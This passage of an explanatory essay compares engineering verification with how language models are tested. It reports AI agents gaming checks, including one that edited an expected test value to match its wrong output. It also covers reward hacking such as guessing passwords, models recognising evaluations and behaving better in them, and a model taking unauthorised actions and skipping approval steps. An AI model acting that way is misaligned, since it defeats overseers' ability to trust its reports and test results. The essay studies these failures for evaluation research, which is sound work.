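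*Scientific Coding with Large Language Models* (Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune, November 2026) followed this with 17 harder tasks, such as simulating metals that deform permanently, and tested 15 models on them. The best, Claude Fable 5.1, wrote a correct program in 87.1% of attempts without being able to run it. But only 49.9% of the tests it wrote were good, compared with 82.6% for GPT-6 Astra, so a model that is good at writing code may still be bad at checking it.

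Hamdi and colleagues also let six models work as agents that could run and revise their programs before submitting them. With the simpler of two setups, Claude Opus 5 had a 96.5% chance of succeeding at least once in three attempts, but only a 77.1% chance of succeeding in all three. The 96.5% figure is useful only to someone who can tell which attempt is right.

To find out why agents submitted wrong programs, Hamdi and colleagues examined all 249 that failed the benchmark's checks. In each of these four cases, the agent's own tests had missed the error:

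| Model and task | What the agent's tests did | Result on the benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, vibrating solid | Used only a cube with sides of length 1 | Failed on a distorted mesh |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, vibrating solid | Allowed an error larger than the expected movement, so an answer of zero would pass | Failed all six checks |
| Kimi K3, hardening metal | Misread a material parameter in the same way as the program | Failed four of five checks |
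| Kimi K3, a second metal task | Replaced a correct expected stress with one that matched the program's wrong output | Failed three of five checks |

A cube is a poor test case because many mistakes don't change the results for it. For example, a program might swap the rows and columns of the matrix that describes an element's shape. This swap leaves the matrix for an upright cube unchanged, so the error would appear only on a distorted element.

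In 73.1% of the 249 failures, the tests covered too few conditions, and in 70.3% they relied on general properties, such as symmetry, that many wrong programs also have. In 28.5%, the program and its tests shared an error. AI judges assigned these labels, and the three initial judges agreed completely on only 104 cases. The analysis left out correct programs, so it doesn't show whether those had better tests.

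Separating the writing of programs from their testing helped. In a small follow-up, GPT-6 Astra wrote the programs and Claude Fable 5.1 tested them, seeing the task description and the compiled program but not the source code. The chance of three successes in a row rose to 88.8%, the highest in the study. With the roles reversed, one of Fable's programs matched a known solution to within about 10⁻¹¹. Astra then ran a metamorphic test. It moved the whole boundary by the same amount, which should have moved every point equally, but an interior point ended up in the wrong place. This revealed an error that the comparison with the known solution had missed.

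Even so, 6 of the 85 programs that Fable approved were wrong. Hamdi and colleagues know this only because they had reference programs. An engineer who asks an agent for a new kind of simulation usually has none, and must rely on tests that may contain the same mistakes as the program.

### Answers that should agree

Much of what language models write comes with no proof to check or program to run, but testers can still ask a model related questions and check whether its answers are consistent. For instance, the probabilities that an event will and won't happen must add up to 100%, so if a model gives 50% and 60%, at least one of them is wrong.

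This failure was common in 2024. In *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) tested language models against ten such rules. On 58% of the question pairs built from forecasting websites, OpenAI's o1-mini, one of the best reasoning models at the time, had a discrepancy at least as serious as answering 50% to one question and 60% to the other. More consistent models also tended to make better forecasts, but when Paleka and colleagues adjusted one model's answers to make them consistent, its forecasts didn't reliably improve. They also point out that a forecaster who always says 50% passes several of the checks.

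Recent models do much better on some checks. Potash (2026), in *Latent Coherence*, tested seven models on the law of total probability. In one example, several sources disagree about whether a textile plant will close by the end of the year, and one source is a newspaper that may be careful or careless. Given the sources' track records, the correct probabilities are:

- The newspaper is careful: 0.258.
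- The plant will close, if the newspaper is careful: 0.114.
- The plant will close, if the newspaper is careless: 0.374.

The overall probability that the plant will close must then be

0.258 × 0.114 + 0.742 × 0.374 = 0.307.

Potash asked for each probability in a separate conversation, so that the model could not adjust one answer to fit another. Suppose a model gave the three probabilities above but answered 0.40 when asked directly about the plant. Potash measures the mismatch in log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), and calls it the residual. Here it is −0.41 − (−0.81), or about 0.4. The residual's average size was 0.08 for GPT-6.1 Sol and 0.12 for Claude Opus 5.5, or less than 2 percentage points. For Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, it was 0.37.

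A model can pass one check and fail another. In *OptimismBench* (2026), five models judged two events together to be more likely than one of them alone in only 0–10% of English cases. The same models put 28–33% of pairs in the wrong order when a probability should have risen or fallen steadily with a dose.

The result of a coherence check also depends on how testers obtain the model's probabilities. *Beyond Calibration* (2026) checked whether a model's probabilities for a statement and its negation added up to one. For the open model Qwen3.8-27B, the average discrepancy was 0.293 when the probability came from the first token (piece of text) of its answer and 0.122 when the model wrote the number out. Some apparent incoherence may therefore come from the measurement.

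### Decisions that should not change

Testers can also change a detail that shouldn't matter and see whether the decision changes. For example, a treatment that 90% of patients survive is the same as one that kills 10%. In *Same Probabilities, Different Advice* (2026), switching between gain and loss wording changed the category of advice in about 35% of matched cases. With conversational prompts, the rate ranged from 14.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 56.5% for GPT-4o-mini, and was 32.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

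Giving models more facts doesn't reliably stop gain-loss wording from affecting their decisions. *Information Access and Gain-Loss Framing in Six Large Language Models* (2026) let models open cards with further details before deciding. The effect of the wording fell clearly below 10 percentage points in only 2 of 18 combinations of model and card limit. The experiment left out reasoning models because an earlier study had found them largely insensitive to this kind of wording.

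A study of clinical decisions found more stable behaviour. *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) reworded the parts of each case that described what the patient valued. For Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, this changed decisions no more often than repeating the same question. Reversing the patient's preferences changed decisions much more often, so the test could detect a change that mattered. These results are compatible with the framing experiments, which used different models and made a bigger change to the wording by switching from survival to death.

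Stable answers can still be wrong. *Too Consistent to Detect* (2025) uses the term *self-consistent error* for the extreme case, in which a model's most likely answer is wrong and 15 random samples all repeat it. In a medical case study, *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs* (2026) found that models that applied concepts more consistently were more vulnerable to clinician-confirmed mistakes, even after allowing for benchmark scores. One explanation is that a model with a firm misconception applies it everywhere, so its answers agree.

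### Is there a stability constant for behaviour?

Potash's residual resembles a physical residual because testers can calculate it from the model's answers without knowing the truth. It also gives a lower bound on error. If two estimates of the same probability differ by 0.41 in log-odds, at least one must be wrong by 0.2 or more.

But it gives no upper bound. Suppose a model says the newspaper is careful with probability 0.5, gives the plant a 0.9 chance of closing if so and 0.7 if not, and answers 0.8 when asked directly. The residual is zero, yet the right answer is 0.307. In Potash's experiment, answers with residuals of at most 0.1 still had average errors of 0.21 to 0.41, depending on the model. (Some of that error came from questions that used words such as "usually", which have no exact probability.)

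For the heated rod, the equation supplied the stability constant that turned a residual into an upper bound on the error. The rules of probability provide no such constant because every coherent set of beliefs satisfies them, even one that is far from the truth.

When a question states every probability needed, the rules of probability allow only one right answer. The average residuals on Potash's simplest questions of this kind were at most 0.055. But a tester can calculate these answers directly and doesn't need the check.

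Testers could instead measure how errors grow with residuals. Potash found that larger residuals went with larger errors within each model, with rank correlations of 0.40 to 0.62. Answers with residuals above 0.5 had 2.2 to 4.8 times the average error of those with residuals of at most 0.1. This relation can help testers decide which answers to review. But it was measured on one set of questions and may change on others, whereas the rod's constant holds for any heat supply.

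For behaviour such as refusing dangerous requests, a stability constant would have to limit how much the model's behaviour can change from one input to another. If a model refused a request in ten wordings, the constant might let us conclude that its chance of complying with an eleventh was below 1%. Nobody has derived such a limit for a large language model. For the models Angell and colleagues tested, the limit would have to be very loose, because simply rewording a request could change the risk so much.

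### Looking inside the model

The most obvious place to look for such a limit is inside the model. Developers know every weight, and the weights fully determine the probability of each reply. Solvers could prove properties of the small collision-avoidance networks directly from their weights. Large language models have far too many weights for that, so researchers look for a simpler description of what the network computes.

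In 2024 Jason Gross and colleagues showed on a tiny scale how this could work. They trained 151 small transformers, the type of network behind language models, to pick the largest of several numbers. They then proved lower bounds on each network's accuracy over all possible inputs. The simplest proof runs the network on every input, but they could write much shorter proofs by using their knowledge of how the network worked. The main obstacle was small, patternless errors in different parts of the network, which added up and made the bounds loose. This problem would probably be much worse in a large model.

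For large models, the evidence is more mixed. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku produced particular answers. When it added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the rough size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had done the sum, the model described the standard school method of carrying the one. Examining the model's internals therefore revealed a process that its own account left out. But the method gave a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts the team tried, and each explanation covered a single prompt.

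Consistency checks on internal activity have the same weakness as those on answers. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues searched inside language models for a signal that behaved like belief, in that it gave a statement and its negation probabilities that added up to one. The next year, Sebastian Farquhar and colleagues proved that many other signals pass this test. Suppose a signal gives "yes" a probability of 1 and "no" a probability of 0 for every question about animals, and the reverse for all other questions. It is perfectly consistent but has nothing to do with truth. When Farquhar's group added random words to the questions, Burns's method often found a signal that tracked those words instead of truth.

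Probes trained on labelled examples have done better. In 2025 Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, trained a probe to detect deception from the internal activity of Llama 3.3 70B. In their tests it caught 95–99% of deceptive replies while flagging 1% of ordinary chat, but they judged this insufficient as a robust defence. A probe is a learned model too, so it needs its own domain of validity. A high score on the kinds of deception tested doesn't show that it would catch other kinds.

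One test in 2025 suggested that using a more general description of the model's concepts does not make detectors transfer better. Researchers at Google DeepMind built detectors from sparse autoencoders, which try to split a model's activity into separate, understandable concepts. On unfamiliar kinds of harmful request, these detectors did worse than simple probes.

The best evidence that internal access helps comes from an audit that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic ran in 2025. They trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. The three teams that had the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only send it prompts, failed. The successful teams searched the training data as well as the model's internal activity, so the result doesn't show what the internal methods could have done alone. Marks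 and colleagues also knew when a team had found the objective because they had planted it, whereas an auditor who finds nothing in an ordinary model can't tell whether it has a hidden objective.

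## What happens when a system is optimised against a test or recognises it?

A test score is a fair estimate of quality only if nobody used that score to choose the thing being tested. Engineers break this condition whenever they search a surrogate for the best design, and AI developers break it when they train a model to score well. Language models may also recognise a test and behave differently during it, a problem that surrogates don't have.

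### Why the best-looking design disappoints

Suppose the simulator would give a drag of 300 counts for each of 10,000 wing designs, and the surrogate's errors are independent and normally distributed, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 3 counts. The designs are equally good, so the one with the lowest predicted drag is the one with the largest error in its favour. That error grows with the number of designs searched.

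| Designs searched | Average drag predicted for the "best" design | Actual drag |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 295.4 | 300 |
| 100 | 292.5 | 300 |
| 1,000 | 290.3 | 300 |
| 10,000 | 288.4 | 300 |

The surrogate is unbiased, with a typical error of about 1%, but its prediction for the chosen design is almost certainly too optimistic. A conformal interval calibrated on random designs doesn't help, because the chosen design is not exchangeable with them.

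Searching is still worthwhile if the designs really differ. Suppose their true drag has a standard deviation of 4 counts and the prediction errors have a standard deviation of 3. The predictions then have a standard deviation of 5, and the best of 100 designs has a predicted drag 12.5 counts below average. About 64% (4²/5²) of that advantage is real, so the engineer gets a wing with 8 counts less drag than average.

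Searching more designs can produce a worse wing when the surrogate is less accurate for unusual designs. Suppose 900 familiar designs have a true drag of 300 counts and prediction errors with a standard deviation of 3, while 100 unusual ones have a true drag of 310 and errors with a standard deviation of 15. The lowest predicted drag is about 290 counts among the familiar designs and about 272 among the unusual ones, so the optimiser picks an unusual wing, which is 10 counts worse than a familiar one. If it had searched only ten designs, nine of them familiar, it would have picked a familiar one about five times in six.

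*Simplified Swarm Optimization for Surrogate-Assisted Reliability Design* (Yeh, 2026) measured this effect in the design of power modules, which switch electric current in vehicles. The design variables were the thicknesses of three layers and the choice of ceramic. Each simulation took almost three hours, so Yeh ran only 60, fitted surrogates to 48 of them and used several optimisers to search for designs with little warping, low stress in the ceramic and low strain in the solder. Yeh then simulated 13 of the designs the optimisers found.

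The surrogate's warping predictions were off by only 0.5% on average. But for the designs chosen for the lowest ceramic stress, its stress prediction was 26% too low. In one case it predicted about 9.6 megapascals, but the simulator gave 13.0, which is higher than the 10.6 of one of the original 60 designs. Most of the designs the optimisers selected had at least one layer at the edge of its permitted range, where there was little training data.

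The stress surrogate was also poor to begin with. Its R² was 0.81 in cross-validation but about 0.31 on the 12 test designs, compared with 0.99 for warping. An accurate surrogate gives an optimiser much less error to exploit.

### Checking, adding data and taking smaller steps

The simplest remedy is to run the reference model on the chosen design before relying on it. The engineer can then add the result to the training data, refit the surrogate and search again. When Yeh did this with the 13 designs, the stress error for the best compromise designs fell from about 15% to between 1% and 3%. For the lowest-stress designs, it fell to 10% and stayed there after another round. None of the new designs had a lower stress than the best of the original 60.

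Part of that last 10% may not be due to the surrogate. When Yeh re-simulated four designs on a finer mesh, the calculated stress changed by up to 16%. Rerunning the original simulation would not have revealed this.

A third remedy limits how far the optimiser can move before someone checks the result. *A trust-region framework for optimization using Hermite kernel surrogate models* (2025) gives the general procedure. The *trust region* is the set of designs within a distance δ of the current one, and each round has four steps:

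1. Fit a surrogate around the current design.
2. Find the design in the trust region with the best predicted score.
3. Run the reference model on it.
4. If the predicted improvement is real, move to the new design. If not, stay put and make δ smaller.

Suppose the current wing has a drag of 300 counts and the surrogate predicts 292 for a new one. If the simulator gives 293, the engineer adopts the new wing. If it gives 303, the engineer rejects the new wing and searches for designs closer to the current one, where the surrogate is probably more accurate.

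This procedure has been proven to converge on a local optimum for many problems. However, it needs many runs of the reference model, and *Surrogate-Based Optimization Techniques for Process Systems Engineering* (2024) notes that engineers rarely use it when those runs take a lot of computation. Restricting the search to designs for which the surrogate has enough training data takes less computation. *Neural-Surrogate Co-Design of Aerodynamic Shape and Control* (2026) applies this restriction only to the flight conditions that each design's manoeuvres would reach. Requiring the surrogate to be accurate in every condition would have ruled out good designs because of conditions they never meet.

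### Reward models fail in the same way

Developers often train language models with a learned surrogate for human judgement. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer fits a *reward model* to predict which answer they would prefer. The developer then trains the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This training acts as the optimiser, and human judgement is the reference.

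In 2022 Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton at OpenAI measured the effect of strengthening this optimisation. Asking people to judge every answer would have taken too long, so they used a large "gold" reward model instead. They trained smaller reward models on its labels, then optimised against those smaller models. One method was best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one with the highest predicted reward.

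They measured the strength of optimisation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average of ln(new probability / old probability) over the answers that the optimised system gives. For best-of-n this is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gold reward followed

gain = d(α − βd),

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain rises at first, peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls, even though the predicted reward keeps rising. With made-up values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the formula gives:

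| Answers to choose from | KL divergence | Gain in gold reward |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.64 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 0.90 |
| 150 | 4.0 | 1.00 |
| 10,000 | 8.2 | 0.81 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 | 0.38 |

Choosing from a million answers gives a worse result here than choosing from four.

Gao and colleagues did not find a clear rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. If the true rewards of possible answers are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, they prove that

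gain ≤ σ√(2 min{K, ln(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the KL divergence allowed, M is the number of comparisons in the data and p is the share of answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The reason is close to the wing example. M comparisons involve at most 2M different answers, and the best of 2M normal draws is only about √(2 ln 2M) standard deviations above the mean.

Extra data therefore helps surprisingly little. With p = 1 and no limit on K, a 500-fold increase in comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, raises the bound by 37%, from 3.8 to 5.2 standard deviations. Aouad and colleagues recommend letting K grow in proportion to the logarithm of the amount of data.

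They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and reward models of 0.6 to 4 billion. For the smallest reward model, a curve proportional to √(ln M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak reward, compared with 57% for a straight line in M. A curve in ln M fitted almost as well. The test used a model in place of people and mostly selected from answers already generated, so it is good evidence about how reward models err but does not show how well the rule fits real human preferences.

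### When people are the reference

All three engineering remedies have a counterpart for reward models. Developers can ask people to judge the optimised model's answers and retrain the reward model on their judgements. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, a 2026 survey, describes work by Wolf and colleagues in which repeating this process slowed over-optimisation, but each round helped less than the last. Yeh's results were similar.

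New judgements can repeat the errors of the people who make them. Suppose people slightly prefer confident answers, whether or not the answers are right. A reward model that predicted their preferences perfectly would still reward confidence, and so would one retrained on new judgements by the same people. In the terms used for the wing, new judgements can show where the surrogate (the reward model) departs from its reference (people's judgements), but not where the reference departs from the truth. Yeh could improve the reference by refining the mesh, whereas developers may have no more careful judge for a long proof or a large program. A proof checker or good tests would help.

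The trust region transfers least well. Developers limit the KL divergence between the trained model and the original, but people are too slow to approve or reject each training step, so the limit is usually set in advance rather than adjusted after each check. KL divergence is also a poor measure of danger, because a model can become much more dangerous while staying well inside the limit. If a bad behaviour goes from one answer in 10,000 to one in 100, that change alone needs a divergence of only about 0.04, compared with 4.0 at the peak in the table.

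A developer can also average the scores of several reward models or use the lowest one. In 2023 Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues found that this reduced the problem without eliminating it, because the reward models often made the same errors. Ensembles of surrogates have the same weakness.

Rewards that don't come from a learned model can fail too. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 describes training tasks in which the model operated a computer. Some showed a login screen but supplied no password, and the training accidentally rewarded the model for guessing one. Every Claude model tested on a separate set of tasks then tried to guess login details in every attempt. Anthropic audited all its computer-use tasks, found that about half rewarded some kind of cheating or left room for it, and removed those from future training for the time being.

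Anthropic had looked for such flaws before training, but partly with older models that weren't capable enough to find them. Checking a reward in advance is generally difficult for this reason, since a weak optimiser may miss flaws that a stronger one will find. On a large set of coding tasks, successful cheating was rare, at about 0.06% of training attempts for Mythos 5.1 and 0.12–0.44% for earlier models. Unsuccessful attempts to cheat were far more common.

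### Cars that recognised the test

Optimising a system against a test can make the test unreliable even if the system cannot recognise that it is being tested. A wing surrogate, for example, receives only a shape, a Mach number and an angle, so it returns the same pressures for the same inputs whether an engineer is testing it or designing an aircraft with it.

Volkswagen's diesel cars did have such inputs. In 2013 researchers at West Virginia University used portable equipment to measure diesel cars' emissions on ordinary roads. A Volkswagen Jetta emitted 15 to 35 times the US limit for nitrogen oxides, and a Passat 5 to 20 times, though both models had passed the official laboratory test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that the cause was software that used signals such as steering wheel position to recognise the laboratory test, and ran the emission controls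 fully only during the test. Volkswagen said that about 11 million cars worldwide had the software.

Repeating the laboratory test would have given a more precise but still wrong answer. The European Union was already developing a road test and made it compulsory for new car models from September 2017. A car must now also meet emission limits on public roads, with a portable analyser attached. Regulators accepted a noisier measurement because it was closer to real driving. The road limit for nitrogen oxides was at first 2.1 times the laboratory limit, and later 1.43 times, partly because portable equipment is less exact.

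Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised emissions tests, and investigators could eventually find it in the code. A language model may learn to tell tests from real use without anyone intending it, because the two look different, and nobody can read its weights as they would read a program.

### How often language models recognise tests

Researchers measure this *evaluation awareness* in three main ways. They look for statements in the model's answers or reasoning, ask the model afterwards whether it was being tested, or look for signals in its internal activity. These methods can give very different results.

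Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open-weight models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. They compared each model's internal activity on 16 pairs of prompts, where one prompt in each pair mentioned a real user and the other an AI evaluator. They then checked whether the difference could separate real users' messages from benchmark questions. For every model, at least one layer gave an AUROC above 0.7, which means that a random benchmark question looked more test-like than a random real message over 70% of the time. (Picking the best of many layers flatters this figure, for the same reason that picking the best of many wings does.)

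The models rarely mentioned that they were being tested. Heidari and colleagues collected 3,000 answers from each model to questions from an honesty benchmark, and an AI judge found any sign of test awareness in between 0.17% and 6.1% of them. The internal signal barely predicted which answers those would be. Counting only explicit statements could therefore miss most recognition, although the internal signal separates benchmark questions from chat and may partly reflect their difference in style.

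Larger commercial models show more awareness of being tested. In October 2025 Anthropic withheld the full results of one group of tests on Claude Haiku 4.5, which placed the model in extreme scenarios where it could commit crimes such as blackmail. Anthropic explained that the model had often said it was being tested, so the company did not trust the results to represent real situations (quoted in Willison, 2025). Heidari and colleagues mention an outside evaluator who declined to assess another model's alignment for the same reason. *Evaluation Awareness*, by hugobowne, reports that in about 29% of transcripts from Anthropic's main behavioural tests of a later model, Claude Mythos Preview, internal signals suggested that the model was considering whether it was being tested.

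A model that mentions tests less often isn't necessarily good news. *Claude Opus 4.6*, by thezvi, reports from Anthropic's system card that the model mentioned tests less often than its predecessor, but that other analysis suggested it could often tell tests from real use without saying so.

The most detailed measurements of whether a model recognises that it is being tested are in the June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic compared its automated safety tests with real programming sessions inside the company, using probes of the model's internal activity, translations of that activity into words, and follow-up questions to the model. All three methods found high awareness of being tested in the safety tests. Awareness was lowest in tests built from real sessions, where the probes gave readings similar to those for real use but the other two methods did not. The three measures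 correlated only weakly, so either there are several kinds of awareness or some of the measurements are poor.

Some tests may be impossible to make convincing. Scenarios that an AI judge rated as more suspicious led to more awareness of being tested on every measure. If a real emergency would look just as suspicious, the model's awareness in the test might not matter much. Anthropic could not check this because it had no comparable real emergencies to examine.

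### Whether recognition changes behaviour

A model could recognise a test and still behave as it would otherwise. To find out whether recognising tests affected Mythos 5's behaviour, Anthropic weakened three internal signals associated with being tested. The experiment used 200 scenarios, chosen partly because the model often mentioned being tested in them. Weakening one signal clearly reduced such statements and increased misaligned behaviour, mainly by making the model more likely to accept claims of authorisation it couldn't verify and to skip approval steps. Weakening the other two had smaller and less consistent effects.

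Anthropic also weakened five unrelated signals, such as the difference between a train arriving and a train leaving. This changed the misbehaviour scores by similar or smaller amounts, so some of the increase may come simply from disturbing the model. The experiment suggests that recognising the tests makes Mythos 5 look modestly better in them, but it doesn't give a reliable figure for how much.

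Recognising a test can also make a model look worse. Anthropic examined worrying transcripts from an early version of Mythos 5.1 and found cases in which the model took an unauthorised action while its internal signals suggested that it regarded the situation as fake. The model might have been more careful if it had believed the situation was real.

The usual statistics don't account for any of this. After 1,000 clean tests, a tester would normally conclude that the failure rate is below about 0.3%. Suppose the model recognised 900 of those tests and always behaves well when it recognises one. Then only the other 100 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect a test, and they are consistent with a failure rate of up to 3%. The tester usually doesn't know which 100 they were. If the model recognised every test, running a million more would provide no evidence about how it behaves when it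 doesn't suspect one. Kaur's condition that good behaviour must extend beyond the tested prompts would then fail, even if the prompts covered the right subjects.

Anthropic reports that its deployed models have mostly behaved as its earlier tests led it to expect, so it would be too strong to call such tests worthless. But independent reviewers have found few tests that closely resemble real use. In *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI*, Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) reviewed 19 studies of traits such as strategic deception and self-preservation, and judged that none had high external validity, meaning findings that would clearly hold in deployment. They also judged the evidence for situational awareness, a broader trait that includes knowledge of being tested, to be slightly negative overall. Their review covered only models released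 up to mid-2025, so it provides little evidence about the models in the newer system cards.

### Tests built from real usage

Replaying real conversations with a new model is the closest thing to a road test before release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took conversations with an existing OpenAI model, from users who had allowed this use of their data, and removed identifying information. They cut each conversation off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, and the researchers compared how often each kind occurred with the rate they measured after release. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

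The replies from replay showed awareness of a test much less often than replies in traditional evaluations, and about as often as replies in real use. In 13 cases, a type of misbehaviour became at least 1.5 times more or less common. Replay predicted the direction of the change correctly in 12 of them. A set of difficult prompts that had caused misbehaviour in the past did so in 7, barely better than chance.

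Forecasts of the actual rates were less impressive. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their predictions before looking at the results. Replay beat the assumption that rates would not change in only 11 of the 20 categories, and its average score was no better. It did beat that assumption in 8 of the 11 categories where rates had changed substantially. The worst prediction was for a form of cheating the researchers call calculator hacking. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the actual figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many.

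Most of the large errors came from differences between the replay software and the real product, especially in how the software reproduced the model's tools. Using conversations with an older model mattered less. With a perfect copy of the product, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5. This is encouraging because developers can probably improve the software, but doing so is harder for agents whose tools read and change files, websites and databases.

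Outside researchers can run a similar test without a company's private records. OpenAI replayed roughly 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection, on five of its models. The forecasts were weaker than those from private data but still informative. People who volunteered their chats may have avoided sensitive subjects. The collection is also several years old, so it can miss new uses and the failures they cause.

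Replay also differs from a road test because the conversation is recorded, so the user can't react to the new model's reply. Williams and colleagues generated only one reply per conversation, since continuing for several turns didn't noticeably improve the forecasts in early experiments. They also left out business customers, programming agents and conversations with attached files, which include many of the uses where a mistake could do the most damage.

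Rare disasters are the hardest to test for. A harm that occurs once in a million replies has less than a 10% chance of appearing in 100,000 replayed conversations. To find out what a model would do if it had an opportunity to sabotage its own safeguards, testers have to invent the situation, and models are most likely to recognise invented situations as tests. Anthropic therefore starts some of its invented scenarios from real sessions, but only sparingly, because those sessions cover few situations and a different model wrote the earlier turns.
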